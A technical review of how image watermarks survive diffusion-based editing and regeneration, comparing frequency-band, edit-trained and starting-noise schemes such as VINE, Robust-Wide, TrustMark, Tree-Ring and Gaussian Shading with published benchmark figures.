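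Real watermarks fit the pattern only roughly. Besides VINE, the four that withstood edits best in Lu and colleagues' tests (StegaStamp, MBRS, SepMark and PIMoG) all put strong patterns in the low band. However, CIN and TrustMark also concentrate on low frequencies and are much less robust. Lu and colleagues suspect that the patterns of these two are too weak and lack the cross shape along the axes of the spectrum that the other four share. Weakness doesn't convincingly explain TrustMark's result, because its PSNR is less than a decibel above VINE-Base's, which means that VINE-Base's watermark has only about a fifth more energy.

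Embedding a watermark in the frequency domain isn't enough to make it survive editing. DWTDCT, a 2007 scheme that combines wavelet and cosine transforms, has almost the same PSNR as VINE-Base, but Lu and colleagues detected it in fewer than 1% of images after each type of edit they tried.

### Stable pictures and stable watermarks

Two other teams measured how well the picture itself survives in each band. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimuFreeMark*, altered 5,000 photographs in five ways: added noise, JPEG compression, slight blur, inpainting (redrawing a masked region) with Stable Diffusion, and regeneration of the whole image with the same model. They counted the central fifth of the frequency range as low and the rest as high, and divided the error in each band by the picture's strength in that band. The relative error was lower in the low band for all five alterations.

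That division makes the result less useful for watermarks. Added noise causes the same average error in every coefficient, but the relative error is smaller at low frequencies because photographs are far stronger there. A watermark benefits from this only if the designer makes it stronger where the picture is strong, as Cox and colleagues did.

In a case study of the editor InstructPix2Pix, *RDSplat* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the spectra before and after editing and found that 48.53% of the energy survived in the low band, 24.07% in the middle band and 0.09% in the high band. These percentages describe the picture rather than the watermark, which could not be isolated without an unmarked copy to subtract.

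RDSplat watermarks 3D scenes made of many soft, coloured ellipsoids, called Gaussians, from which a program can render a photograph-like view from any angle. Zhao, Chen and colleagues write a 100-bit message only into ellipsoids that are large, sharply resolved by the cameras and seen from many sides, reasoning that these form the coarse structure that editors keep.

The message was unreadable despite the retained energy. After edits by InstructPix2Pix, the same editor as in the case study, RDSplat's bit accuracy was only 57.2% in the main tests, little better than guessing. The average over seven kinds of diffusion edit was 70.1%. Many edits in those tests ruined the picture because the scenes were unlike the editors' training images. On more suitable scenes, accuracy was 65% after InstructPix2Pix and 88% after DiffEdit, another text-guided editor. Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the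 weakness to training with blur, which doesn't fully capture changes in content.

They also note that low-band embedding fails when an edit is strong enough to remove most of the original's low-frequency energy, and the watermark with it. They argue that this hardly matters, because such an image comes mostly from the model and the prompt, so tracing it to the original would be meaningless. This argument is reasonable for copyright in a picture's details, but less persuasive for a photographer whose composition survives under new lighting, or for a service that wants to know whether an edited image started as an AI-generated one.

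### Setting the strength band by band

Low-band changes last longer but are often easier to see, especially in smooth areas. The low band also has few coefficients. A circle covering the lowest fifth of the frequency range contains about 3% of all coefficients. To match the PSNR of a watermark spread evenly over the whole spectrum, a watermark confined to that circle must change each coefficient about 5.6 times as much.

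A designer therefore needs a separate strength for each band, and preferably for each part of the image. Cox and colleagues' formula does some of this automatically by scaling each change to the coefficient it alters. Tang and colleagues add a penalty based on a map of the "just noticeable difference", which estimates how much each part of the image can change before a viewer notices. The penalty is heavier in smooth areas and lighter in textured areas, where changes are harder to see. They first train with a weak penalty so that the watermark can be read accurately, then make the penalty five times heavier to improve the image's appearance. The final system carries 64 bits at 39.2 decibels.

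StegaStamp lacks such a constraint, and of the watermarks that Lu and colleagues examined, it has the strongest low-band pattern and one of the lowest PSNRs.

### Two bands of the latent representation

*BiSLW* (Pandit, 2026) spreads the watermark across several frequency bands of the latent representation instead of the pixels. It mainly marks generated images, after the diffusion model finishes denoising and before the decoder produces pixels. It can also mark an existing image by encoding it first.

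BiSLW takes the cosine transform of each latent channel and splits the coefficients into low and high bands at a quarter of the frequency range. Two small networks then write the same message, an identity code for tracing the image, into the two bands. Their outputs are multiplied by 0.8 in the low band and 0.3 in the high band, then added to the coefficients. To read the message, the system encodes the image back into latent space, estimates the bits from each band separately and averages the two estimates. Training penalises disagreement between the estimates.

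Pandit compared this design with versions that use only one band. Zhao, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for RDSplat, where large ellipsoids are the low band and small ones are the high band.

| System and measure | Low band only | High band only | Both bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiSLW, PSNR (dB) | 38.96 | 37.12 | 37.71 |
| BiSLW, bit accuracy after combined distortions | 88% | 90% | 93% |
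| RDSplat, PSNR (dB) | 21.70 | 22.09 | 21.51 |
| RDSplat, bit accuracy after DiffEdit | 81% | 73% | 83% |
| RDSplat, bit accuracy after diffusion upscaling | 77% | 71% | 80% |

In BiSLW, the low band gave better fidelity and the high band gave better robustness, which looks like the opposite of the usual rule. Most of this conflict disappears when pixel frequencies are distinguished from latent frequencies.

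In a common layout, each position in the latent grid stands for 8×8 pixels, so the finest pattern the grid can hold repeats every 16 pixels. BiSLW divides its bands at patterns that repeat every 64 pixels, and its "high" band runs from there down to about 16 pixels. Tang and colleagues count everything coarser than about 10 pixels as low, which would make both of BiSLW's bands low. The correspondence between latent and pixel frequencies is loose, because the decoder network turns latent values into finer texture within each 8×8 patch, but BiSLW's high band is clearly not the fine pixel detail that Lu and colleagues saw vanish.

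The tests also differ. BiSLW's combined-distortion test applied cropping, resizing, rotation, blur, contrast and brightness changes, and JPEG compression in sequence, with no generative edit. Pandit also tested diffusion regeneration without a new instruction, and the full system kept 96% bit accuracy at a moderate noise level and 92% at a higher one. Pandit didn't include the single-band versions in that test, so the results can't show which band survived.

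Even for ordinary distortions, the high band's advantage is doubtful. The high-band version's lower PSNR means that its mean squared error was about 50% higher. In the two-band system, turning up both strengths until the PSNR fell from 38.2 to 36.95 decibels raised accuracy from 89% to 95%, so a stronger signal alone could explain the high band's two-point gain. The reported accuracies also vary by more than two points. For 48-bit messages in generated images, the full system's accuracy after the combined distortions is 93%, 94% or 98%, depending on the table.

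The low-band version may have a higher PSNR because BiSLW's low band contains only about 5% of the latent coefficients, which leaves fewer to change. PSNR does not measure whether viewers would notice those changes more.

SimuFreeMark provides a cleaner comparison of pixel and latent watermarks. It separates out the low pixel frequencies, encodes that blurred picture into latent space, adds the message there, decodes the result and restores the original fine detail. Tang and colleagues also built a version that writes the message directly into the pixels of the same blurred picture. Both versions had a PSNR of about 39 decibels. After regeneration with Stable Diffusion, bit accuracy was 92.3% for the latent version and 77.1% for the pixel version. Choosing a low pixel band helps, but the form of the signal within that band also matters. The latent version may have done better partly because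 SimuFreeMark uses Stable Diffusion's own encoder and decoder, so the test doesn't establish that the gain carries over to an editor with a different latent space.

### SpecGuard and the finest detail

Unlike the low-band designs, *SpecGuard* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2025) avoids low frequencies because they contain most of what viewers perceive. It applies a wavelet transform and selects the sub-band of diagonal differences, which holds the finest detail in the image. It then applies a Fourier-type transform to that sub-band and adds the message to the coefficients inside a circular mask, with neural network layers before and after. The inverse transforms rebuild the image with the other three sub-bands unchanged. The decoder repeats the two transforms and compares each value with a threshold learned in training.

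Fidelity is high, with a PSNR of 42.9 decibels for a 128-bit message. Splitting the image a second time, which moves the message to coarser detail, lowered the PSNR to 36.3 decibels and bit accuracy on unaltered images from 99% to 89%. This is consistent with the view that coarser changes reduce fidelity more, although the second split also leaves only a quarter as many coefficients.

The robustness results are harder to explain. Alam and colleagues report that SpecGuard's detection accuracy averaged 98.2% after diffusion regeneration, compared with 94.3% for StegaStamp. Lu and colleagues' evidence suggests that a signal in the finest detail should be among the first that regeneration removes. The watermark may have survived partly because regeneration was fairly light in these tests and a trained decoder can find traces too faint to show on a spectrum plot. But SpecGuard also scored 100%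 across blurs with kernels of 4 to 20 pixels, which the design as described does not explain, because a 20-pixel blur normally leaves almost nothing in the finest wavelet band.

The strength settings also raise a question, because PSNR falls from 40.8 to 38.1 decibels as the strength goes from 5 to 15, as expected, but then jumps to 42.9 at 20, the chosen setting. Alam and colleagues did not test instruction-following editors such as InstructPix2Pix. Some of the Photoshop AI filters they tested come closer to this kind of editing, and bit accuracy after one of them, style transfer, was 85%. SpecGuard is weak evidence for putting a watermark in fine detail until another team reproduces its regeneration and blur results.

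### When one edit damages every band

A second copy of the watermark in another frequency band helps if the two copies fail under different distortions. Blur destroys fine patterns and spares coarse ones, so a coarse copy is a useful backup. A backup helps less against diffusion noise, which affects every band at once. This includes noise in latent space, which is equally strong in both of BiSLW's bands. The channel formula for the noising step depends on the watermark's total energy, and splitting that energy between two bands does not increase it.

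BiSLW's results suggest that errors in its low-band and high-band copies of the watermark are partly correlated, even under ordinary distortions. Bit accuracy was 88% using the low band alone, 90% using the high band alone, and 93% when the two were averaged. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, averaging would have given about 96%.

A ruined copy can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the low band alone gives 90% of the bits correctly and an edit has reduced the high band to pure noise of the same size. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a plain average of the two gets only about 82% right. A decoder should therefore give more weight to the more reliable band. Pandit found that learned weights did no better than plain averaging, but tested them only under the combined distortions, where both bands survived. Weighting ought to matter when an edit destroys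 one band.

RDSplat provides the most direct test of redundancy under generative edits. Marking every ellipsoid instead of only the large ones raised bit accuracy by two points after DiffEdit and three after upscaling, but lowered image fidelity by 0.2 decibels and took about 100 minutes per scene instead of 6. Choosing the low band over the high band raised accuracy more, by eight and six points respectively. These comparisons used 128×128 renderings of 3D scenes, so the gains may differ in size for photographs.

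Some edits damage the watermark in every band. When Lu and colleagues used a model to turn still images into short videos, nearly all the patterns faded across all of the bands, and no watermark in their benchmark was detectable in more than 40% of the frames they checked. They suspect movement is responsible, because when objects and the camera move, the layout no longer matches the one the encoder marked. Copies of the watermark at other frequencies shift along with the picture.

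Repeated editing can degrade a watermark in the low band too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues ran a 3D editor that applies InstructPix2Pix to one view of a scene after another and updates the scene each time. RDSplat's message was still detectable after 100 rounds but close to chance after 300, because each round rewrote some of the coarse structure that carried it. Extra copies in fine detail would probably not have helped, since an editor that redraws the coarse structure usually redraws the texture too.

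## Training the watermark against edits

Cox and colleagues chose by hand which coefficients would carry their watermark. A neural encoder can learn where to put the message if its training includes the kinds of damage the image will later undergo. In *HiDDeN* (2018), Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder together with a distortion layer between them, and many later post-hoc watermarks follow the same scheme. Generative edits are especially hard to include in the distortion layer, because training has to pass an error signal backwards through the editor.

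### The loss and its weight

Training adjusts both networks to reduce a single number, the loss, which compares the message $m$ with the decoder's estimate $\hat{m}$ and the image $x$ with its marked copy $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{message}}(m, \hat{m}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(x, \tilde{x})$$

The first term grows with the reading errors and the second with the visible change. Raising the weight $\lambda$ gives cleaner images but more reading errors. Some designs put the weight on the message term instead, so raising it has the opposite effect.

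In *TrustMark*, Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023) trained two versions of their watermark with different values of this weight. On a set of high-resolution photographs, a weight of 27.5 gave a PSNR of 42.4 decibels and 95% bit accuracy after random distortions. A weight of 20 lowered the PSNR to 40.2 decibels and raised bit accuracy to 97%.

The weight on visual quality must start low. Otherwise, the encoder can get a perfect visual score by leaving the image unchanged, which gives the decoder nothing to learn from. Bui and colleagues start with a weight of 0.05 and no distortions, and train on one repeated batch of images with different messages. Once the decoder can read the messages, they add distortions and raise the weight.

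The contents of the distortion layer largely determine what the watermark survives. Zhu and colleagues trained several versions of a 30-bit watermark, some with no distortions, some with one kind and one with all kinds. After JPEG compression, the version trained without distortions had a bit accuracy of 50%, while the version trained on simulated JPEG reached 85%. The version trained on all kinds did nearly as well in most tests as those trained on a single kind, but its PSNR in the brightness channel was 33.6 decibels, compared with 44.6 without distortions.

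HiDDeN had to simulate JPEG during training because JPEG rounds numbers, and rounding gives no usable gradient. Its substitute deletes most of the high-frequency coefficients, which removes roughly the same information. The watermark trained on this substitute also survived real JPEG compression. VINE later used the same idea for generative edits, training the watermark on substitutes for them.

TrustMark's distortion layer applies a random flip, crop and resize to every training image, plus two of fifteen other distortions such as compression, blur, noise and colour shifts. It includes no generative edits. The networks work at 256×256 pixels, so for a larger image TrustMark computes the watermark's pixel changes on a shrunken copy, enlarges them and adds them to the original.

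### Why a diffusion edit is hard to train through

To improve the encoder, training has to work out how a small change in the encoder's parameters $\theta$ would affect the reading errors. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{message}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{message}}}{\partial y}\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial \tilde{x}}\; \frac{\partial \tilde{x}}{\partial \theta}$$

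Here $y$ is the damaged image that the decoder receives. The middle factor describes how $y$ changes when the marked image changes. For a blur, this takes one quick calculation. A diffusion edit runs a large network 20 to 50 times, and the calculation must go back through every run using its intermediate values, so memory use grows with the number of runs. Recomputing those values instead of storing them saves memory but takes longer.

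The feasibility of training a watermark through a full editor depends on the scale. Lu and colleagues call it nearly infeasible for large editors. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEMARK*, train a watermark through the whole of InstructPix2Pix, but with 256-pixel images and a separate model for each instruction. They also point out that the method needs access to the editor's internals, which rules out editors that run only as a remote service.

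According to *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), JigMark learns from pairs of images before and after editing, without any backward pass through the editor. It can therefore train on any editor's outputs, but it only detects whether a watermark is present and cannot carry a free-form message.

### Training through the last steps of an edit

In *Robust-Wide*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) run a complete 20-step InstructPix2Pix edit during training but calculate gradients through only the last three steps, the most their GPU memory allowed.

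This shortcut works because InstructPix2Pix starts from pure noise and receives the encoded original as an extra input at every step, so the last three steps alone still connect the output to the marked image. (For the same reason, the payload ceiling for noised images does not apply to this editor.) In an editor that receives the original only as a noised starting point, cutting off the early steps would leave the encoder with no error signal.

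The loss has four terms, which penalise changes to the pixels, changes to the latent representation, reading errors after the edit and reading errors before it. The last term was essential. When Hu and colleagues removed it, bit accuracy stayed at 50% both before and after editing. They suggest that the decoder cannot find the signal if it is trained only on edited images.

With a 64-bit payload, Robust-Wide has a PSNR of 41.9 decibels, and its decoder misreads 2.7% of the bits after an InstructPix2Pix edit. When it was trained without the edit, the PSNR was 55.4 decibels, but the message was unreadable after editing. Training with the edit therefore made the watermark's energy about 22 times as high. A 256-bit version misread 4.2% of the bits, with a PSNR of 39.2 decibels. Errors were most common in the images that the edit changed most.

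Hu and colleagues also tested editors that were not used in training. The error rate was 1.0% with a ControlNet version of InstructPix2Pix and 9.3% with MagicBrush. Both are closely related to the training editor. The first was trained on the same dataset, and MagicBrush is InstructPix2Pix with further training on human-made examples. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the watermark would perform against an editor with a different design.

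### Blur as a stand-in for editing

VINE instead trains on distortions that stand in for edits and take little compute. Because edits and blurs both remove fine patterns, Lu and colleagues added five kinds of blur (pixelation, defocus, zoom, motion and Gaussian) to the usual compression, noise and colour changes. They then built several versions of the system to measure each part's contribution. They report detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

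| Encoder and training | PSNR (dB) | Detected after InstructPix2Pix | Detected after UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary distortions | 38.2 | 64.2% | 32.6% |
| Small network, plus blurs | 35.9 | 81.0% | 62.1% |
| Small network, plus blurs and InstructPix2Pix | 31.2 | 96.0% | 84.6% |
| SDXL-Turbo, plus blurs (VINE-Base) | 40.5 | 96.3% | 80.9% |
| SDXL-Turbo, plus blurs and InstructPix2Pix (VINE-Robust) | 37.3 | 97.5% | 86.9% |
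| Same as VINE-Robust, but with random starting weights | 35.2 | 96.1% | 84.7% |

Adding blurs to the training nearly doubled detection after edits by UltraEdit, an editor never used in training. It also lowered the PSNR by 2.4 decibels, which means the watermark had about 70% more energy, so part of the gain may come from the stronger signal.

Lu and colleagues recovered the lost fidelity by replacing the small encoder with SDXL-Turbo, a pretrained model that is easy to train through because it generates an image in a single step. An added network merges the photograph with the payload, and SDXL-Turbo processes the result with an empty text prompt to produce the marked photograph. SDXL-Turbo normally loses detail when it compresses images, so the team added connections that carry the detail past the compression stage. These connections alone raised the PSNR from 36.8 to 40.5 decibels and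 detection after UltraEdit from 71% to 81%.

The last two rows separate the effect of pretraining from that of a bigger network. Starting from SDXL-Turbo's learned weights instead of random ones raised PSNR by two decibels but detection by only one or two points. Pretraining therefore mainly improves fidelity, while much of the robustness comes from the architecture and the training distortions.

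In addition to blurs, VINE-Robust trains on real InstructPix2Pix edits in its final stage, using a straight-through estimator. The forward pass runs the actual edit, but the backward pass treats the edit as if it had changed nothing, replacing the middle factor in the chain rule with 1. This takes almost no extra memory. The resulting error signal is crude, and training never converged when Lu and colleagues used it from the beginning. It works as a refinement once the encoder and decoder share a code.

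### Results by type of edit

To test VINE, Lu and colleagues built a benchmark called W-Bench, which compares it with eleven earlier watermarks on 512×512 photographs. It covers four types of edit:

- Regeneration, which adds noise and removes it again without a new instruction. One variant adds random noise, and the other runs the diffusion model backwards to find noise that leads to the image.
- Global editing from a text instruction, with InstructPix2Pix, MagicBrush and UltraEdit.
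- Local editing inside a mask covering 10–60% of the picture, with UltraEdit and ControlNet-Inpainting.
- Image-to-video generation with Stable Video Diffusion.

The table gives detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate, averaged over several strengths of each edit. All four watermarks carry 100 bits.

| Edit | TrustMark | StegaStamp | VINE-Base | VINE-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration, random noise | 9.2% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 99.7% |
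| Regeneration, model run backwards | 34.2% | 92.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 77.7% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| MagicBrush | 85.9% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 94.6% |
| UltraEdit, whole image | 43.5% | 51.2% | 80.9% | 86.9% |
| UltraEdit, masked | 76.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| ControlNet-Inpainting | 59.8% | 99.1% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 39.6% | 30.9% | 25.4% | 36.3% |

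VINE-Robust leads in most rows, but StegaStamp, which changes images far more visibly, does better after ControlNet-Inpainting, and TrustMark does better after video generation.

VINE-Robust performed well at every regeneration strength tested, while VINE-Base did well mainly at the weaker settings. Even the strongest setting was moderate, with a noise level of 240 on a scale that normally runs to 1,000. Under common noise schedules, that leaves more than half of the image's signal power. For global edits, Lu and colleagues varied how strongly the editor followed the text, rather than how much noise it added. With InstructPix2Pix, both VINE versions and StegaStamp stayed detectable at high rates across that range.

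### One edit, then several

A newer paper by another team, *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), compares four watermarks, including Robust-Wide, on artworks, faces and everyday objects. The fourth, WAM, is a 32-bit watermark designed to survive ordinary processing. The table gives bit accuracy after one InstructPix2Pix edit of each kind and, in the last two columns, after cropping or mirroring the unedited image.

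| Watermark | Content | Attribute | Style | Spatial | Average | Crop | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Wide | 99.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 53.9% | 45.2% |
| VINE | 94.5% | 89.9% | 85.0% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 50.4% | 46.5% |
| TrustMark | 89.9% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| WAM | 89.4% | 80.5% | 73.3% | 83.7% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Robust-Wide's lead comes from a test on InstructPix2Pix, the editor it was trained with. VINE-Robust was also trained with InstructPix2Pix, whereas TrustMark was trained without any generative editor and still averaged 86.9%. That is easily enough for detection, but reading the message would require heavy error correction. The comparison also favours the methods with shorter payloads.

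The last two columns matter more for a designer. Cropping or mirroring the picture, which any phone can do, reduced both edit-trained watermarks to about the level of guessing. VINE's training distortions include no crops or flips, and Robust-Wide was trained without ordinary distortions. TrustMark, which was trained on crops and flips, lost almost no accuracy. A watermark that survives a repainted background but not a crop is of little use on social media, so designers have to train against generative edits as well as the older distortions.

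Tang and Bharati also applied up to four edits in a row, either repeating one kind of edit or mixing edits with ordinary processing. The watermarks' accuracy fell gradually with each step. The paper's best-known conclusion is that the first edit causes most of the loss, but its figures for this, 63–93% of the total loss when one kind of edit was repeated, are for protective pixel changes meant to make an editor fail and should not be applied to watermarks. Hu and colleagues likewise found that errors in Robust-Wide increased with repeated InstructPix2Pix edits, although the message was still readable after three.

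Tang and Bharati also ran the same edits with Stable Diffusion 2.1, but their main comparison and the scores above all use InstructPix2Pix. The ranking in the table therefore does not show which watermark would do best with an unfamiliar editor.

### Overfitting to known editors

The main objection to edit training is that developers train a watermark to survive the editors they chose, while users move on to other editors. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of distortions cannot prepare a watermark for the open-ended range of edits people make.

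Their tests with FLUX.1 Kontext are the strongest evidence for this. In W-Bench, VINE-Base was detectable nearly twice as often as TrustMark after UltraEdit edits. Both watermarks were often lost after Kontext edits, even at a more lenient 1% false-positive rate, and VINE-Base's lead was at most eight percentage points on any of the three sets of pictures. With so few test images, a lead of that size is too small to establish any advantage.

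A second test suggests that a watermark can also depend on the model it was built from. In the TRACEMARK study, Wu and colleagues gave each of 100 users a different message and measured how often the decoded bits identified the right user after an edit. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The watermarks they tested included RoSteALS, which hides its message in the latent space of an autoencoder from the Stable Diffusion family.

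| Watermark | Generative model used in design or training | Right user after InstructPix2Pix | Right user after SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | None | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| RoSteALS | Stable Diffusion-type autoencoder | 97.5% | 24.9% |
| Robust-Wide | InstructPix2Pix | 91.7% | 64.8% |
| VINE-Robust | SDXL-Turbo, then InstructPix2Pix | 52.9% | 92.2% |

The two editors changed the images by almost the same amount, measured in a common latent space, so edit strength does not explain the reversal. RoSteALS and Robust-Wide did best on InstructPix2Pix, which is based on Stable Diffusion, while VINE-Robust did best on the model it uses as its encoder. Wu and colleagues note that the comparison does not isolate the cause, since the watermarks differ in many other ways.

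Training a watermark against one editor also helps it survive others. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with the small encoder, adding InstructPix2Pix to training raised detection by 15 points on that editor and by 22 on UltraEdit, although the watermark's energy also roughly tripled.

The TRACEMARK study makes a cleaner comparison between otherwise identical networks trained with and without InstructPix2Pix edits. With an ordinary 100-bit decoder, the edit training raised the share of users correctly identified after InstructPix2Pix edits from 41% to 76%. The reported averages imply a gain of about 18 points across three editing set-ups absent from training: two settings of SD-Turbo (a fast relative of Stable Diffusion) and an editor called ChordEdit. On unedited images, however, the training lowered correct identification from 98% to 88%. The test images came from the training pool, so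 the gains on new photographs could be smaller.

Some apparent failures on new editors depend on image size. With 256-pixel images, VINE-Robust identified the right user in 6% of cases on average across those three set-ups, and Robust-Wide in 17%. At 512 pixels, the size both were released for, the figures were 99.7% and 98.2%. Robust-Wide therefore generalised well to these editors at 512 pixels, although Lu and colleagues had suspected it would not. Size probably matters because the watermark's patterns cover more pixels in a larger picture, which makes them coarser relative to the patches that the editor compresses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TrustMark hardly improved at the larger size. Image size also does not explain the Kontext results, since Kontext edited every picture at 512 pixels.

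Developers can also add new editors to the training as they appear, but this may help only images marked afterwards. Wu and colleagues tried to detect existing watermarks by retraining the VINE and TrustMark decoders on Kontext edits. On bedroom pictures, detection stayed between 15% and 23%, no better than with the original decoders. The retrained decoders memorised their training examples and did little better than chance on new ones. Increasing TrustMark's training set from 400 edits to 3,200 made no difference, although all the edits came from the same 50 photographs.

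The encoder therefore probably has to change as well. Training an encoder through Kontext looks feasible despite the editor's size. Wu and colleagues trained Kontext itself to preserve existing watermarks, and they calculated gradients through only the last 6 of its 28 steps. Kontext, like InstructPix2Pix, receives the original image at every step, so gradients from those 6 steps could also reach a watermark encoder.

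## Placing the watermark in the generator's starting noise

A service that generates images can hide a watermark message in the random noise from which its diffusion model starts, rather than adding it to the finished picture. The model then turns that noise into a picture as usual. To read the message, a detector estimates the starting noise from the picture.

### From noise to picture and back

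For a 512×512 image, Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from a latent array $z_T$ of 4×64×64 numbers, 16,384 in all, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At each step a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ takes the current latent $z_t$ and the prompt $c$ and predicts the noise in it. The sampler uses that prediction to estimate the clean latent,

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

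and then moves to a slightly lower noise level:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\;\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$$

After about 50 steps, the decoder network turns the result into pixels. The sampler, called DDIM, adds no new randomness, so the same noise, prompt and settings always produce the same picture. Different starting noise produces a different picture for the same prompt, perhaps with the dog on the left instead of the right.

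The detector encodes the image into latent space and runs the denoising steps in reverse, a process called inversion. Recovering $z_t$ exactly from $z_{t-1}$ would require the network's prediction at $z_t$, which the detector has not computed yet, so it uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead. Each substitution causes a small error, and the errors accumulate. The detector usually doesn't have the prompt, so it runs the network with an empty one. Even if the image has not been edited, the detector recovers only a rough copy of the starting noise, so the message has to be readable from that copy.

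PSNR is a poor measure of fidelity here because it compares the watermarked picture with the one the same prompt would have given without the watermark. The user never sees that other picture and loses nothing if the watermarked one is just as good. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, a benchmark from October 2026, pictures with a full-strength Tree-Ring watermark had a PSNR of only 13 decibels relative to their unwatermarked versions. (The small-signal bound on payload does not cover such large differences.) Researchers instead use FID, which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs (lower is better), and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better).

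### Tree-Ring

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach. The method takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, replaces the coefficients near the centre with a pattern of concentric rings, and transforms the result back. It uses the Fourier transform because writing the pattern directly into the noise might leave a visible trace in the image. The detector inverts the image to estimate the starting noise, takes the Fourier transform of that estimate, and adds up the absolute differences between its central coefficients and the secret pattern. A small total means the watermark is present.

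Tree-Ring is a zero-bit watermark. A service could give each user a different ring pattern, but the patterns are hard to tell apart after inversion. Lee and Cho (2025), in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, tested it with 2,048 patterns and identified the right one in only 30% of unaltered images.

*METR* (2024) points out that the rings also keep the noise from following the bell curve, and the generator was trained to start only from noise that does. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) warns that if a watermark shifts all of a generator's images systematically, attackers can try to estimate that shift.

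### Gaussian Shading

Gaussian Shading carries 256 bits and leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged. It copies the message 64 times to fill all 16,384 positions and encrypts the copies with a stream cipher, so that the resulting bits look like coin flips. Each encrypted bit $b$ then decides the sign of one number in the starting noise:

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{b + u}{2}\right)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rank on the bell curve into a value. The value comes from the lower, negative half of the curve if $b$ is 0 and from the upper, positive half if $b$ is 1. Since zeros and ones are equally common, the values together follow the ordinary bell curve. The detector inverts the image to estimate the starting noise, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

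The repetition makes up for poor inversion. If the detector recovers only 60% of the signs correctly, and the errors are independent, the vote gets about 95% of the message bits right. At 70%, the vote recovers all 256 bits in nearly 90% of images.

If a service reuses the same key and message, every image starts from noise with the same pattern of signs, and only the sizes of the numbers change. Two such arrays have a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0 for independent noise, so the images are likely to resemble each other more than they should. Using a new key for every image restores the variety, but the service then has to store the keys and find the right one before it can decrypt anything.

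### The pseudorandom-code watermark

Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song designed the PRC watermark, which avoids this choice. It also sets the signs of the starting noise, but takes them from a pseudorandom error-correcting code. Encoding the same message twice with the same key gives two different sign patterns, and even a large collection of these patterns should look like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. A service can therefore use one key for all its images. The October benchmark's configuration uses a 512-bit message.

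The key defines many small groups of positions in the noise and a rule for the signs in each group, such as having an even number of negative values. About half the groups follow the rule by chance in unmarked noise, but nearly all do in marked noise, so the detector tests whether the share is above half.

This structure tolerates fewer errors than a vote. If the detector recovers each sign correctly with probability $q$, a rule covering three signs still holds with probability

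$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (2q-1)^3\right)$$

At $q = 0.9$ that is 76%, but at $q = 0.7$ it is 53%, barely above chance. A detector can still combine the results of thousands of such rules, but PRC has less margin than Gaussian Shading.

### Restoring the Fourier symmetry

Lee and Cho found that Tree-Ring loses part of its own pattern before generation even begins. The starting noise consists of real numbers, and the Fourier transform of a real array is always symmetric. Each coefficient is the complex conjugate of the one opposite it:

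$$F[M-k,\, N-l] = \overline{F[k,l]}$$

Tree-Ring's rings break this rule, so transforming them back gives complex numbers, and the software discards the imaginary parts. This replaces each coefficient with the average of itself and the conjugate of the coefficient at the opposite frequency. If both are $30 + 40i$, the average of $30 + 40i$ and $30 - 40i$ is 30, so the imaginary part is lost. The detector then compares the image with a pattern that is half missing.

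Lee and Cho build the symmetry into the pattern from the start. They write it only into the central 44×44 positions of the 64×64 latent grid, so that cropping the edges does less damage. They call this repaired version of Tree-Ring "HSTR". A second scheme, HSQR, splits a QR code holding up to 72 bits between the real and imaginary parts. It changes only the sign of each random coefficient and keeps its size.

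The repair brings the noise closer to the bell curve. A standard statistical test rejected 7% of HSTR's noise arrays as not fitting the curve, compared with 23% of Tree-Ring's. With 2,048 IDs, average identification accuracy rose from 11% to 78% with the symmetry and to 89% with the central placement. Unlike Tree-Ring, HSTR also has a second key in another latent channel, so the symmetry may not account for all of the improvement.

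The next table compares image quality and robustness. RingID is another variant of Tree-Ring, with stronger rings that are easier to tell apart. The last two columns average results over unaltered images and 11 distortions. These distortions include compression, cropping and diffusion regeneration, but not edits that follow a new instruction.

| Scheme | FID | CLIP score | Human rating (1–5) | Detected at 1% false positives | Correct ID or message |
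|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 26.4 | 0.326 | 3.54 | 65.5% | 11.4% |
| RingID | 27.1 | 0.324 | 2.82 | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| HSTR | 25.1 | 0.329 | 3.86 | 97.1% | 88.9% |
| HSQR | 24.9 | 0.330 | 3.69 | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Gaussian Shading | 24.8 | 0.330 | not rated | 99.3% (bit accuracy) | 82.1% |

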